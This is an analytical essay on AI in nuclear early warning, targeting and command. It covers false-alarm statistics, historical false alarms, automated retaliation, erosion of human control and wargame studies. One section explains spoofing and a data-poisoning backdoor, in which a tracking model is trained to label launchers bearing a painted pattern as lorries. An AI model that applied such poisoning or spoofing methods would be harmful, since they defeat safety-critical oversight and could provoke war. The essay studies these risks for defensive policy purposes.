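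Recent wars provide mixed evidence. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* notes that Israel badly reduced Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles and that Ukraine hit Russian strategic bombers. It concludes that China's nuclear forces are more vulnerable in the near term than the number of weapons suggests. However, the American war with Iran in 2026 shows how slow hunting for missiles can be. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, with AI helping to track and sort them. Months into the conflict, American drones were still searching for hidden missiles and drones. Destroying 90 per cent of a missile force in a month would be a great success in a conventional war, but if the missiles were nuclear, the enemy would have had a month to retaliate with the remaining 10 per cent.

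AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the more worried view, but its list of requirements shows how hard a disarming strike would be. The attacker must simultaneously prevent a launch on warning, destroy every submarine within minutes and destroy the mobile launchers. AI that solved one of these problems would achieve little by itself against a state that relied on several kinds of force, though it could matter much more to a state that relied on only one.

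Better satellites also have stabilising effects. Governments that can count each other's weapons and see whether those weapons are on alert have less need to assume the worst. A large constellation is harder to destroy than a few big satellites. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 communication satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would always be high above the horizon from any point on Earth. A state that uses large constellations for warning and communication has less reason to fear that an attack would cut it off from its forces.

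Watching known bases for signs that launchers are about to disperse may be both the easiest and the most dangerous use of surveillance. Even if launchers are hard to find once they disperse, satellites can detect their preparations to leave. A rival that believes war is imminent then has a short period in which to attack them. Dispersing in a crisis to protect a force could therefore provoke a strike on it. The hiding state could also try to blind the satellites watching it. If those satellites also carried warnings or orders for nuclear forces, an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear war.

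### How much an alarm is worth

A warning system almost never sees a real attack, so even a very accurate one can produce mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows why:

chance that an alarm is real = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

The prior is the estimated chance, before checking the sensors, that an attack is under way. Suppose it is one in a million for any given hour (all numbers here are invented). The sensors detect almost every real attack and give a false alarm in one of every 100,000 hours without an attack. In 100 million hours there would be about 100 attacks and 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm is real is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9 per cent.

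If a second sensor fails independently of the first, both would give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But suppose both sensors pass their data through the same AI software, which makes them err together once in a million hours.

| Source of the alarm | False alarms | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 hours | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 10 billion hours | 99.99% |
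| Two sensors with a shared AI layer | About 1 in 1 million hours | 50% |

Shared software that fails once in a million hours, or about 114 years, is extremely reliable by ordinary standards, yet it removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. That failure rate would also be very hard to verify, because engineers would need about three million hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340 years, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher. Simulations could run many years' worth of data in parallel, but they would test only the situations that somebody had thought to simulate.

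AI could also make warnings more trustworthy. If better software cut a single sensor's false alarms to one in a million hours, the chance that its alarm was real would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. The safest arrangement in this example is therefore a separate classifier for each sensor, trained on different data, with people comparing the results. Militaries interested in AI tend to want to fuse everything into one picture instead. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Admiral Correll, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission because they help it interpret "vast data streams". The quoted passage doesn't specify whether those streams include missile warnings.

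Leaders' prior estimate of the chance of an attack matters at least as much as the sensors. If leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack in a given hour at one in a thousand, an alarm from a single sensor is 99 per cent likely to be real. That figure is correct if the prior estimate is correct, but the estimate may rest on a misreading. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that in November 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise, Able Archer. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff, suggests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could quickly add intelligence about an adversary's readiness to the assessment of an alarm. This could be valuable, but if the same software produced the prior estimate and interpreted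 the sensor data, a single mistake could make both point wrongly towards an attack.

The more vulnerable a country's forces are, the less certain its leader needs to be that an attack is real before launching on warning. Suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake would do 100 units of harm, and that waiting through a real attack would do 10 units more harm than launching on warning, because some weapons would be lost. Launching on warning then makes sense only if the chance that the attack is real is above 100 ÷ 110, or 91 per cent. If a rival's better tracking raises the harm from waiting to 50, the threshold falls to 67 per cent. With a completely secure second strike, waiting does no extra harm, and no alarm justifies launching. An unreliable warning system is therefore more dangerous when a rival can track the country's forces well. The worst case is a leader who believes that two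 sensors have independently confirmed an attack, doesn't know that they share software, and so puts the chance that the attack is real at 99.99 per cent when it is 50.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because a technician had put a training tape into an operational computer. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, writes that the computer then "inexplicably" sent the data to the main warning centres. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders decided not to respond.

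Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the 1979 NORAD tape for a real attack. He reasons that a realistic tape contains exactly what the sensors would report, so only someone who could look beyond the sensor data would recognise the mistake. But this depends on where the false data enter. The satellites' own data remained correct in 1979, which is how officers discovered the error. Software that received those data directly might have detected the conflict at once, but software that received only the output of NORAD's computer could not have.

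The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty computer chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to other command centres, in the same form as a real warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Early on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 incoming missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 missiles, while displays at the Pentagon showed different numbers at different times. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific, and the alert lasted 33 minutes.

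The false warning recurred three days later, after engineers had restored the same computer configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews again started their engines. A Pentagon memo in the National Security Archive states that "nothing irreversible" had been done. A briefing, also in the archive, shows that the Air Force then changed its procedures so that bomber crews would respond only if NORAD had enough confidence in the warning or the sensors themselves reported an attack.

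Ordinary error-checking, without AI, could have caught this fault, because the missile count jumped from 2 to 200 and differed between command centres. It is more troubling that officers took half an hour to end the alert when they already had direct satellite and radar data showing no attack. They were following a checklist that had no step for deciding that the display was broken.

The alarm of 26 September 1983 is the best historical argument for using AI in early warning. Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be false (UPI, 2019). The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile exhaust. A classifier trained on many such reflections might have rejected them. But the system's designers hadn't anticipated those conditions, and a classifier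 trained only on the conditions they did anticipate could have made the same mistake. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, which he could not have learned from any sensor.

These cases also suggest how optimistic the calculation above is. One false alarm in 100,000 hours is about one every 11 years, but the American system had one in November 1979 and three more in May and June 1980. Long argues that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing, partly automated system. He may be right, but he gives no false-alarm rate for either.

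### Spoofing and data poisoning

So far, the false alarms have been accidents. An adversary could also cause errors deliberately, and the error rates measured in testing would then no longer be a reliable guide.

Spoofing means feeding false signals to a system that is working properly, for example with a decoy, an imitation radio transmission or false data on a hacked link. Data poisoning happens earlier, while the system is learning. For example, a state's spy could add a few hundred images to the set used to train a rival's tracking model, showing launchers with an unusual pattern on the roof, all labelled "lorry". The model learns that the pattern means a lorry, and it still passes its tests because none of the test images contains the pattern. The spy's state can then disguise its real launchers by painting the pattern on them, without having to break into the system during the war.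 AI Frontiers' commentary notes that making AI robust against such manipulation has historically proved very difficult.

A state that spoofs a rival's tracking system makes its own launchers safer, but it makes a first strike less attractive only if the rival suspects the deception. A rival that suspects nothing may attack with full confidence in a target list that is half wrong, in which case the deception would save launchers without preventing war.

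Spoofing a warning system is nearly always dangerous. An attacker might do it to hide a real launch, or to cause so many false alarms that operators stop believing them. A third country or a terrorist group might fake an attack to make two enemies fight each other, though faking an attack on one's own nuclear-armed rival seems suicidal, since the rival might retaliate. An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that people must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent spoofing and hallucination. Decoys could fool radars long before AI existed, so this probably means keeping people in control permanently.

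### Decision time and adaptive targeting

Faster analysis gives leaders more time only if nothing else changes. Suppose a missile would arrive 25 minutes after detection. If analysts need 8 minutes to assess the warning and officers need 5 to transmit an order and launch, leaders have 12 minutes to decide. Software that halves the assessment time gives them 16. If the rival then fields a weapon that arrives 10 minutes sooner, leaders have only 6. They won't want to give up the software, because without it they would have 2. But they still have less time than the 12 minutes they started with.

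According to AI Frontiers' commentary, hypersonic glide weapons shorten warning time mainly because they can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. A state with good satellites may lose less time. Fetter and Sankaran think infrared sensors in low orbit could track such weapons in flight.

Leaders can also use the time they save to launch sooner. If each side knows that the other can now assess, decide and launch in half the time, each has to plan for less warning. A participant in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay can prevent escalation because it leaves time for diplomacy. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States took hours or even days to build a picture of the Soviet missiles, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*. Some of the most dangerous American ideas came in the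 first few days, and there was time to drop them. In 2019, however, the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, quoted in *Out of the Loop Again*, suggested that shrinking decision times might mean the United States needed an automated response system based on AI.

Faster analysis also doesn't help when something else causes the delay. On 3 June 1980, within about three minutes of the first false reading, NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing. Conferences and procedures took up the remaining half-hour, and a faster computer would have saved very little of it.

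Adaptive targeting is the use of AI that most directly links speed to a first strike. When a launcher leaves its base, the software calculates which weapon could reach the new position and which target that weapon would no longer cover. Long describes a version that operates during an attack. If a missile fails at launch, the software finds a replacement and assesses whether the switch is worthwhile.

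Movement protects a launcher because the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. After an hour, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. The real area would be smaller, because the launcher can't drive in every direction. If that hour consists of 30 minutes of processing and 30 minutes of missile flight, cutting the processing to 5 minutes shrinks the area to about 1,700 square kilometres, which is still a lot of ground to destroy. Cutting the flight to 5 minutes as well shrinks it to about 140. Adaptive targeting therefore threatens mobile forces mainly when combined with fast weapons, or with weapons that can receive new coordinates in flight.

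The Strategy Bridge essay describes how AI in warning and targeting could make a crisis harder to control. One side moves its launchers, the other side's sensors track them, and each move requires a countermove. Intelligence gathering was slow during the Cold War, which dampened that cycle, and AI could speed it up considerably. Countries may also be tempted to destroy nuclear launchers with conventional weapons because this may look like a fairly safe way to limit the damage from a war, though the country losing the launchers would probably not see it that way.

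Kimball wants to keep AI out of both adaptive targeting and the selection of targets for nuclear war plans. Long agrees that letting AI redesign an attack in real time would be risky, even if a president authorised it, but he thinks doing so could use weapons more efficiently, so a state might need fewer of them. Lin distinguishes the two uses by how much time people have to check the targets. They can check a list that software helped draw up in peacetime, but not one that changes by the minute.

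### Where AI could reduce error

Long makes the most detailed case for using AI in nuclear forces. He thinks the risk is modest or negligible in maintenance and logistics, where software can predict which parts will fail and keep track of equipment. He suggests such software might help prevent errors like those of 2007, when the US Air Force mishandled nuclear weapons and components. In planning, American analysts already use machine learning to sort satellite images because there are too many for people to examine. Long thinks this may reduce mistakes like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. That example is less convincing, because the planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Better image recognition wouldn't have helped unless the software also had a correct record of who used the building.

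Johnson accepts in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that AI could also help commanders avoid groupthink and persisting with failing plans because of what they have already put into them. But he concludes that decision-support tools would be "fundamentally destabilizing" if they replaced human judgement, partly because they might encourage leaders to act confidently when they should be cautious. People's tendency to over-trust machines would make this worse.

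The experts disagree most clearly about decision support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as relatively low-risk and likely to be stabilising. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable thought it could present "extreme risks". The two assessments may refer to different software. Long points out that decision support could mean anything from putting the president's binder of nuclear options on a tablet to having software recommend one of them, with the risk increasing at each step.

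Lin offers criteria that would help settle such arguments for a particular system. AI is less risky if its mistakes have minor consequences, people have time to review its output, and that output can be tested against a clear truth. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can keep working without the AI, somebody can limit the damage when it fails, and companies already use something similar. Predictive maintenance does well on nearly all of these criteria.

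Early warning does badly on most of these criteria, but it includes two different tasks, recognising a rocket and judging whether a nuclear attack is under way. Engineers can test a classifier on the first task because sensors have recorded many missile tests and space launches, but they cannot test it on the second. The optimists therefore have a stronger case for using AI in individual sensors than for using it to interpret the combined data from all of them.

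Nuclear posture also affects the risk. Lin points out that a state without vulnerable silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whatever software produced it. The deciding evidence on tracking would come from exercises in which one side hides its launchers by every means it has and the other uses software to look for them. A government that ran such exercises would have good reason to keep the results secret.

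The most important figure for warning is how often several sensors would be wrong at the same time, with and without AI. For the existing system, this figure would have to come from operational records, which may be poor. In 1980, investigators learned that NORAD's computers and communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, and that nobody had kept a record of these errors before June of that year.

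## How human control is given up or worn away

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 ended harmlessly because people examined the warnings and were free to reject them. A government can give up that safeguard deliberately, through delegation, by building a machine that launches weapons or passes on the authority to launch them. It can also lose the safeguard unintentionally, through silent drift, in which officials keep the final say while software does more and more of the work that leads up to it. Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern the launch decision, so they do much more to prevent delegation than to prevent drift.

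### Why a state might automate retaliation

Automated retaliation is a response to the fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Leaders can also prepare for such an attack by authorising officers in advance to fire if they lose contact. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. A government that doubts its officers' loyalty or nerve might automate retaliation instead.

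The best-known example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. In the usual account, somebody first had to switch it on. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. In most accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it would also have fired communication rockets to carry the order to the forces.

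This account is less certain than its detail suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the Soviet Union deployed the system, but Horowitz treats that as disputed in a later article. His sources include a magazine article, a 1993 book and interviews with two Soviet insiders, recorded in 1990 and 1993. They are much stronger evidence for a system that passes on authority after a decapitation strike than for one that could launch with nobody involved.

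Perimeter might even have made a Soviet leader more patient, because he would have had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning if retaliation no longer depended on his survival. But this benefit depends on the system never registering something else as an attack. An earthquake could shake the seismic sensors and cut the communication lines at the same time, which is presumably one reason for measuring radiation as well.

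The analysts Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated response system for the United States. They argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave so little time to respond that a first strike could cripple American command before it retaliated. In their view, an enemy who knew that retaliation was automatic would have no reason to strike first.

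Their worry about command is reasonable, but a machine is a drastic solution for a country whose submarines would survive the attack. The submarines would still need an order, and more communication routes or a clearer line of succession could supply one. The machine would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose it would prevent a decapitation strike that otherwise had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year (an invented figure). If an accidental launch would be about as bad as that strike, the machine is worth having only if it launches by mistake less than once in 10,000 years on average, and nobody could test it for long enough to confirm that.

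### Automated threats in a crisis

Automation could also serve an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way.

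They tested the idea on British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Everyone first read a version in which he didn't mention nuclear weapons, then one in which he threatened to launch at least one at the first sign of a NATO attack. Some respondents read that Putin would keep control of the launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected missiles or strike aircraft. Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions of the nuclear threat, in random order.

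| Effect of automating the explicit threat | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents and date | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | 12 points higher | Higher | 39.1% instead of 38.5%, not significant |
| Willingness to attack anyway | Lower (20% strongly opposed, instead of 11%) | Lower, but not significantly | Support about 9 points lower |
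| Perceived chance of accidental use | 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% instead of 26.3%, not significant |

Participants in the first sample read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might include an override.

Much of the effect on the public came simply from making the threat explicit. In the first sample, 35 per cent thought Russian nuclear use was likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for attacking Russian forces fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they made respondents keener on military spending and less keen on disarmament. Automating the threat didn't significantly increase these effects.

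The results for MPs matter most, because MPs are closest to the people who would decide, but they are mixed. Automation made MPs less willing to attack but did not make them think a nuclear response was more likely. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The difference was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz introduce the study by saying that automated threats were "more credible", which is true of the public samples but not of the MPs.

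The scenario also made the threat unusually easy to believe, because British and American intelligence confirmed that the system was on. In reality, a government could announce an automated system and secretly leave a person in charge. To convince its rival, it would have to reveal how the system worked, which would also help the rival deceive or hack the system.

The danger of an accident is partly what makes such a threat effective, but an aggressor who threatens NATO with a hair-trigger system is exposed to that danger too for as long as the crisis lasts. If the system had a 0.1 per cent chance each day of mistaking a routine flight for an attack, the chance of at least one mistake in a 60-day crisis would be about 6 per cent. After such a mistake, Russia would face retaliation for a war that its leaders hadn't chosen to start. If NATO automated its response too, each system might react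 to the other before anyone could intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, before prices recovered.

### From filtering reports to setting the pace

Human control can begin to erode when the meaning of "human in the loop" narrows. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), the phrase has historically covered people who "verify and analyze the information" from command systems and deal with faults, as well as the person who decides on a launch. It now more generally means that a person makes the final decision. A government that uses the narrower meaning could automate all the checking and still claim to keep a human in the loop.

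Human control probably starts to wear away when software filters intelligence, because there is too much for people to read. Suppose ten reports suggest an attack is coming and ten suggest it isn't, and all twenty pass through three software filters. Each filter keeps 95 per cent of the alarming reports it receives and 80 per cent of the reassuring ones. On average, about nine alarming reports and five reassuring ones reach the leader. No filter is badly wrong, but together they make evenly balanced evidence look like a fairly strong case for an attack.

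This problem is older than machine learning. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed. Schwartz and Horowitz say that this bias contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983. A leader could easily have mistaken the program's estimate for an independent assessment when it largely reflected his own side's views.

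Software then ranks what is left. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this in conventional targeting. An analyst asks for targets and gets a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. She picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft with weapons. If the target starts to move, the software generates new options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The analyst makes a choice at every point, but only among options the software gives her.

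The options may leave out something important. The Arms Control Association gives the example of software that plans a limited conventional strike early in a war between nuclear powers. If trained on poor data, the software might underestimate the risk of escalation and include among its targets a communications site that the enemy also uses for its nuclear forces. The officer who approves the plan may never have considered attacking nuclear command, but the enemy could think that a first strike has begun.

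Finally, commanders have to work at the software's speed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American unit using the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. These gains are hard to reverse. If most of the 2,000 people move to other work, too few are left to do the analysis by hand or to notice when the software does it badly. Commanders who slow down to check the software's output will also fall behind the units around them.

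An organisation can come to defer routinely to automated systems without anyone intending to give up control. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that established practice favoured the automated settings. Operators were still responsible for the weapon, but overruling it had become the exception.

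None of these steps breaks a rule against automated launch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't cover decision-support systems. Officials have paid these systems less attention because a person still gives the order.

### When people follow machine advice

How much drift matters depends on whether people question the software's advice. Horowitz and Kahn tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received an adviser's opinion and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as a person or an algorithm, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong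 at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the comparison holds, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more trusting of algorithms than an officer with no training.

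The curve measures reliance, though, not error, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one is using the advice well. The downward part of the curve is also less certain than the rest because the sample included very few experts. Only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they followed the algorithm. Those who got every practice question wrong changed their answers on its advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Participants learned straight away whether their practice answers were right. Officers who assess nuclear warnings get no such feedback from real attacks, so they have little reason to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

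Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, wrong advice from the algorithm misled the cadets in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The totals seem to include the rounds with correct advice, which couldn't mislead anyone and so lower both percentages. When the algorithm was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

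The cadets therefore did better, and their military training may be the reason. The experiment can't show that, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This finding is much less secure. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But the reported total is 516, nearly all of the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice that the design would have given 236 cadets. The count therefore probably includes many rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet, who then had no reason to switch.

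Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was a person or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as tested was no more accurate in the experiment than the untested one, so the cadets were responding to a label. Trusting that label is sensible if the armed forces test thoroughly. If Hegseth's 30-day rule shortens the tests but the label stays the same, officers will trust the software more than they should.

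Neither experiment closely resembles a nuclear crisis. Participants could compare a picture with a guide, but an officer who sees only a combined assessment may have nothing to compare it with. The main danger of filtering is that people won't notice what the software fails to show them, and the experiments tested only how people respond to right or wrong advice. Both also used software with no track record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be least likely to check a warning system that has been right for ten years.

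### Six minutes and three ranked options

Suppose a president has six minutes to respond to a warning. A screen shows a fused assessment, a single judgement that software has built from many sources, which puts the chance that missiles are on their way at 94 per cent. The screen also lists three ranked options: launch all the land-based missiles, launch half of them, or wait. An officer takes one minute to explain the assessment and one for each option, which leaves two minutes for questions.

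The president can legally choose any of the options, but whether she has real control depends on what she can find out and whether she can act on it without unacceptable risk.

| What she needs | What she could ask | When the answer doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When does waiting start to cost us something? | The software calculated the deadline, and nobody present can check it |
| Independent evidence | Has anyone confirmed this without the software? | The confirming sensors feed the same program |
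| Knowledge of error rates | How often has it shown 94 per cent and been wrong? | It has shown 94 per cent only in exercises |
| Authority to wait | What happens if I do nothing? | The missiles will be destroyed, or the plan goes ahead unless she stops it |

She would also need to know what the ranking measures. Suppose the software ranks the options by how many of the country's missiles would escape destruction on the ground. Launching everything scores 100, launching half scores 50 and waiting scores 0. Waiting would come last even if the chance of a real attack were 4 per cent instead of 94. A ranking that also counted the harm of starting a war by mistake might put waiting first. Choosing between these rankings is a political judgement, but an engineer may have made that choice years earlier.

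Almost nothing on this list can be arranged within the six minutes. A separate source of evidence, a record of the software's errors and forces that can survive a delay must all be in place long before the crisis. The Arms Control Association recommends separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise launches, and requiring a person to translate the output of one into the other. This would prevent some accidents, but the person provides no check on the machine's figure if they simply retype it.

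The same conditions apply to officers further down the chain, who may have more chance to catch a mistake than the president does. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported missiles that early-warning radars hadn't picked up, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was able to report a malfunction instead of an attack. He is often praised for his instinct, but War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* mentions that he also had the radar evidence. If one program had merged the satellite and radar data into a single score, he might have had neither that evidence nor a reason to look for it.

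### Leaders who want to keep the decision

Some analysts think the whole worry is exaggerated because no government would surrender its power to launch. AI Frontiers published a strong version of this argument in June 2026. Political leaders are confident people who would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish any who tried. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share power, and in China the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military had published found none for nuclear decisions. (Secret projects wouldn't appear in such a list, so this is fairly weak evidence.)

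The argument is mostly convincing as an answer to delegation, but it is weakest on what happens after the leader dies. The American presidents who gave officers advance authority weren't giving up power they expected to use themselves, and neither would a Soviet leader who relied on Perimeter. A leader can insist on deciding everything while alive and still want a machine to act after their death.

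The commentary says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. This is much less convincing as an answer to drift, where there may be no conflict to notice because the software has supplied the facts from which the leader forms that judgement. A proud and decisive president is no better protected than a timid one, and may ask fewer questions. The commentary also warns that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If software ranks the options, it determines which idea they hear first.

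### Human error

One objection to relying on human judgment is that people make mistakes too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. More trust in the machine would have saved lives in this case. Petrov's example alone is therefore not enough reason for a government to refuse all automation, because the next officer might act as the Vincennes crew did.

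In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose weighing both kinds of error with event trees, which engineers in the nuclear power industry use to trace how an accident could unfold and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose that software produces false evidence of an attack once in 10 years, automatic cross-checks miss it once in 1,000 cases, and officers miss it once in 100. If a launch follows whenever both checks fail, the risk is 1 in 1 million per year. If the officers come to rely on the software and miss half of the false reports that reach them, the risk rises 50-fold, to 1 in 20,000 per year, even though a human is still in the loop. Saltini and Pan suggest a limit on accidental launches of, for example, 1 in 10 million per year, which the system would exceed in both cases.

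These numbers are invented, and Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failures are especially hard to estimate. But the method shows why an imperfect person can still be a valuable safeguard. An officer who misses one false report in ten still stops 90 per cent of those that get past the machines, provided his mistakes are independent of theirs. Drift removes that independence, because an officer who sees only what the software shows him will usually be wrong when it is wrong.

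The case for replacing people is weakest for the launch decision, because even perfect knowledge that missiles were coming wouldn't settle whether to kill millions of people in return. Armed forces could test human control over the work leading up to that decision by planting false assessments in drills and counting how often officers reject them. If officers almost never do, their approval adds little, whatever the official policy is.

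## What wargames and simulations have found

Researchers study how two nuclear states might react to each other through wargames, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis, and more recently through simulations in which language models play the leaders. Planting false assessments in drills would show only how one country's officers treat their own software. None of the studies reported here compares a full arms-race world with a human-controlled one, but several vary something that differs between the two, such as how secure a state's command system is, how much it knows about its rival's AI, or whether people or machines decide.

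### Cyber weapons against nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to study the security of command systems. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over one of its regions. In about three hours, the team planned a response to that crisis and then to a worse one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

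The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first group had a cyber exploit, a way to hack into the neighbour's NC3 and stop it from launching nuclear weapons. The second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither. The briefings about having an exploit and about facing one used almost the same words, including "a high probability of success".

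| | Neither | Vulnerability only | Exploit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | 28% | 28% | 41% | 38% |
| Used nuclear weapons in the first crisis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis | 0% | 0% | 21% | 11% |

About ten teams (9 per cent) used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit had made no difference and the groups were of similar size, the chance that all of these teams would have it is about 1 in 1,000. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much less informative, because it amounts to about three teams.

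In the game, no team's plan cited fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons, although much of the earlier literature had predicted that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons would hurry to use them. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second thought it had made them more restrained. Some doubted that their weapons would launch. The hope of disarming the neighbour was far more dangerous than the fear of being disarmed. Of the 43 teams whose plans described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 included the cyber exploit.

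Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the briefing told these teams that the exploit would probably work. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. A little over 30 per cent of them included one in their plans for the second crisis, although their briefing said they had no access to the neighbour's system.

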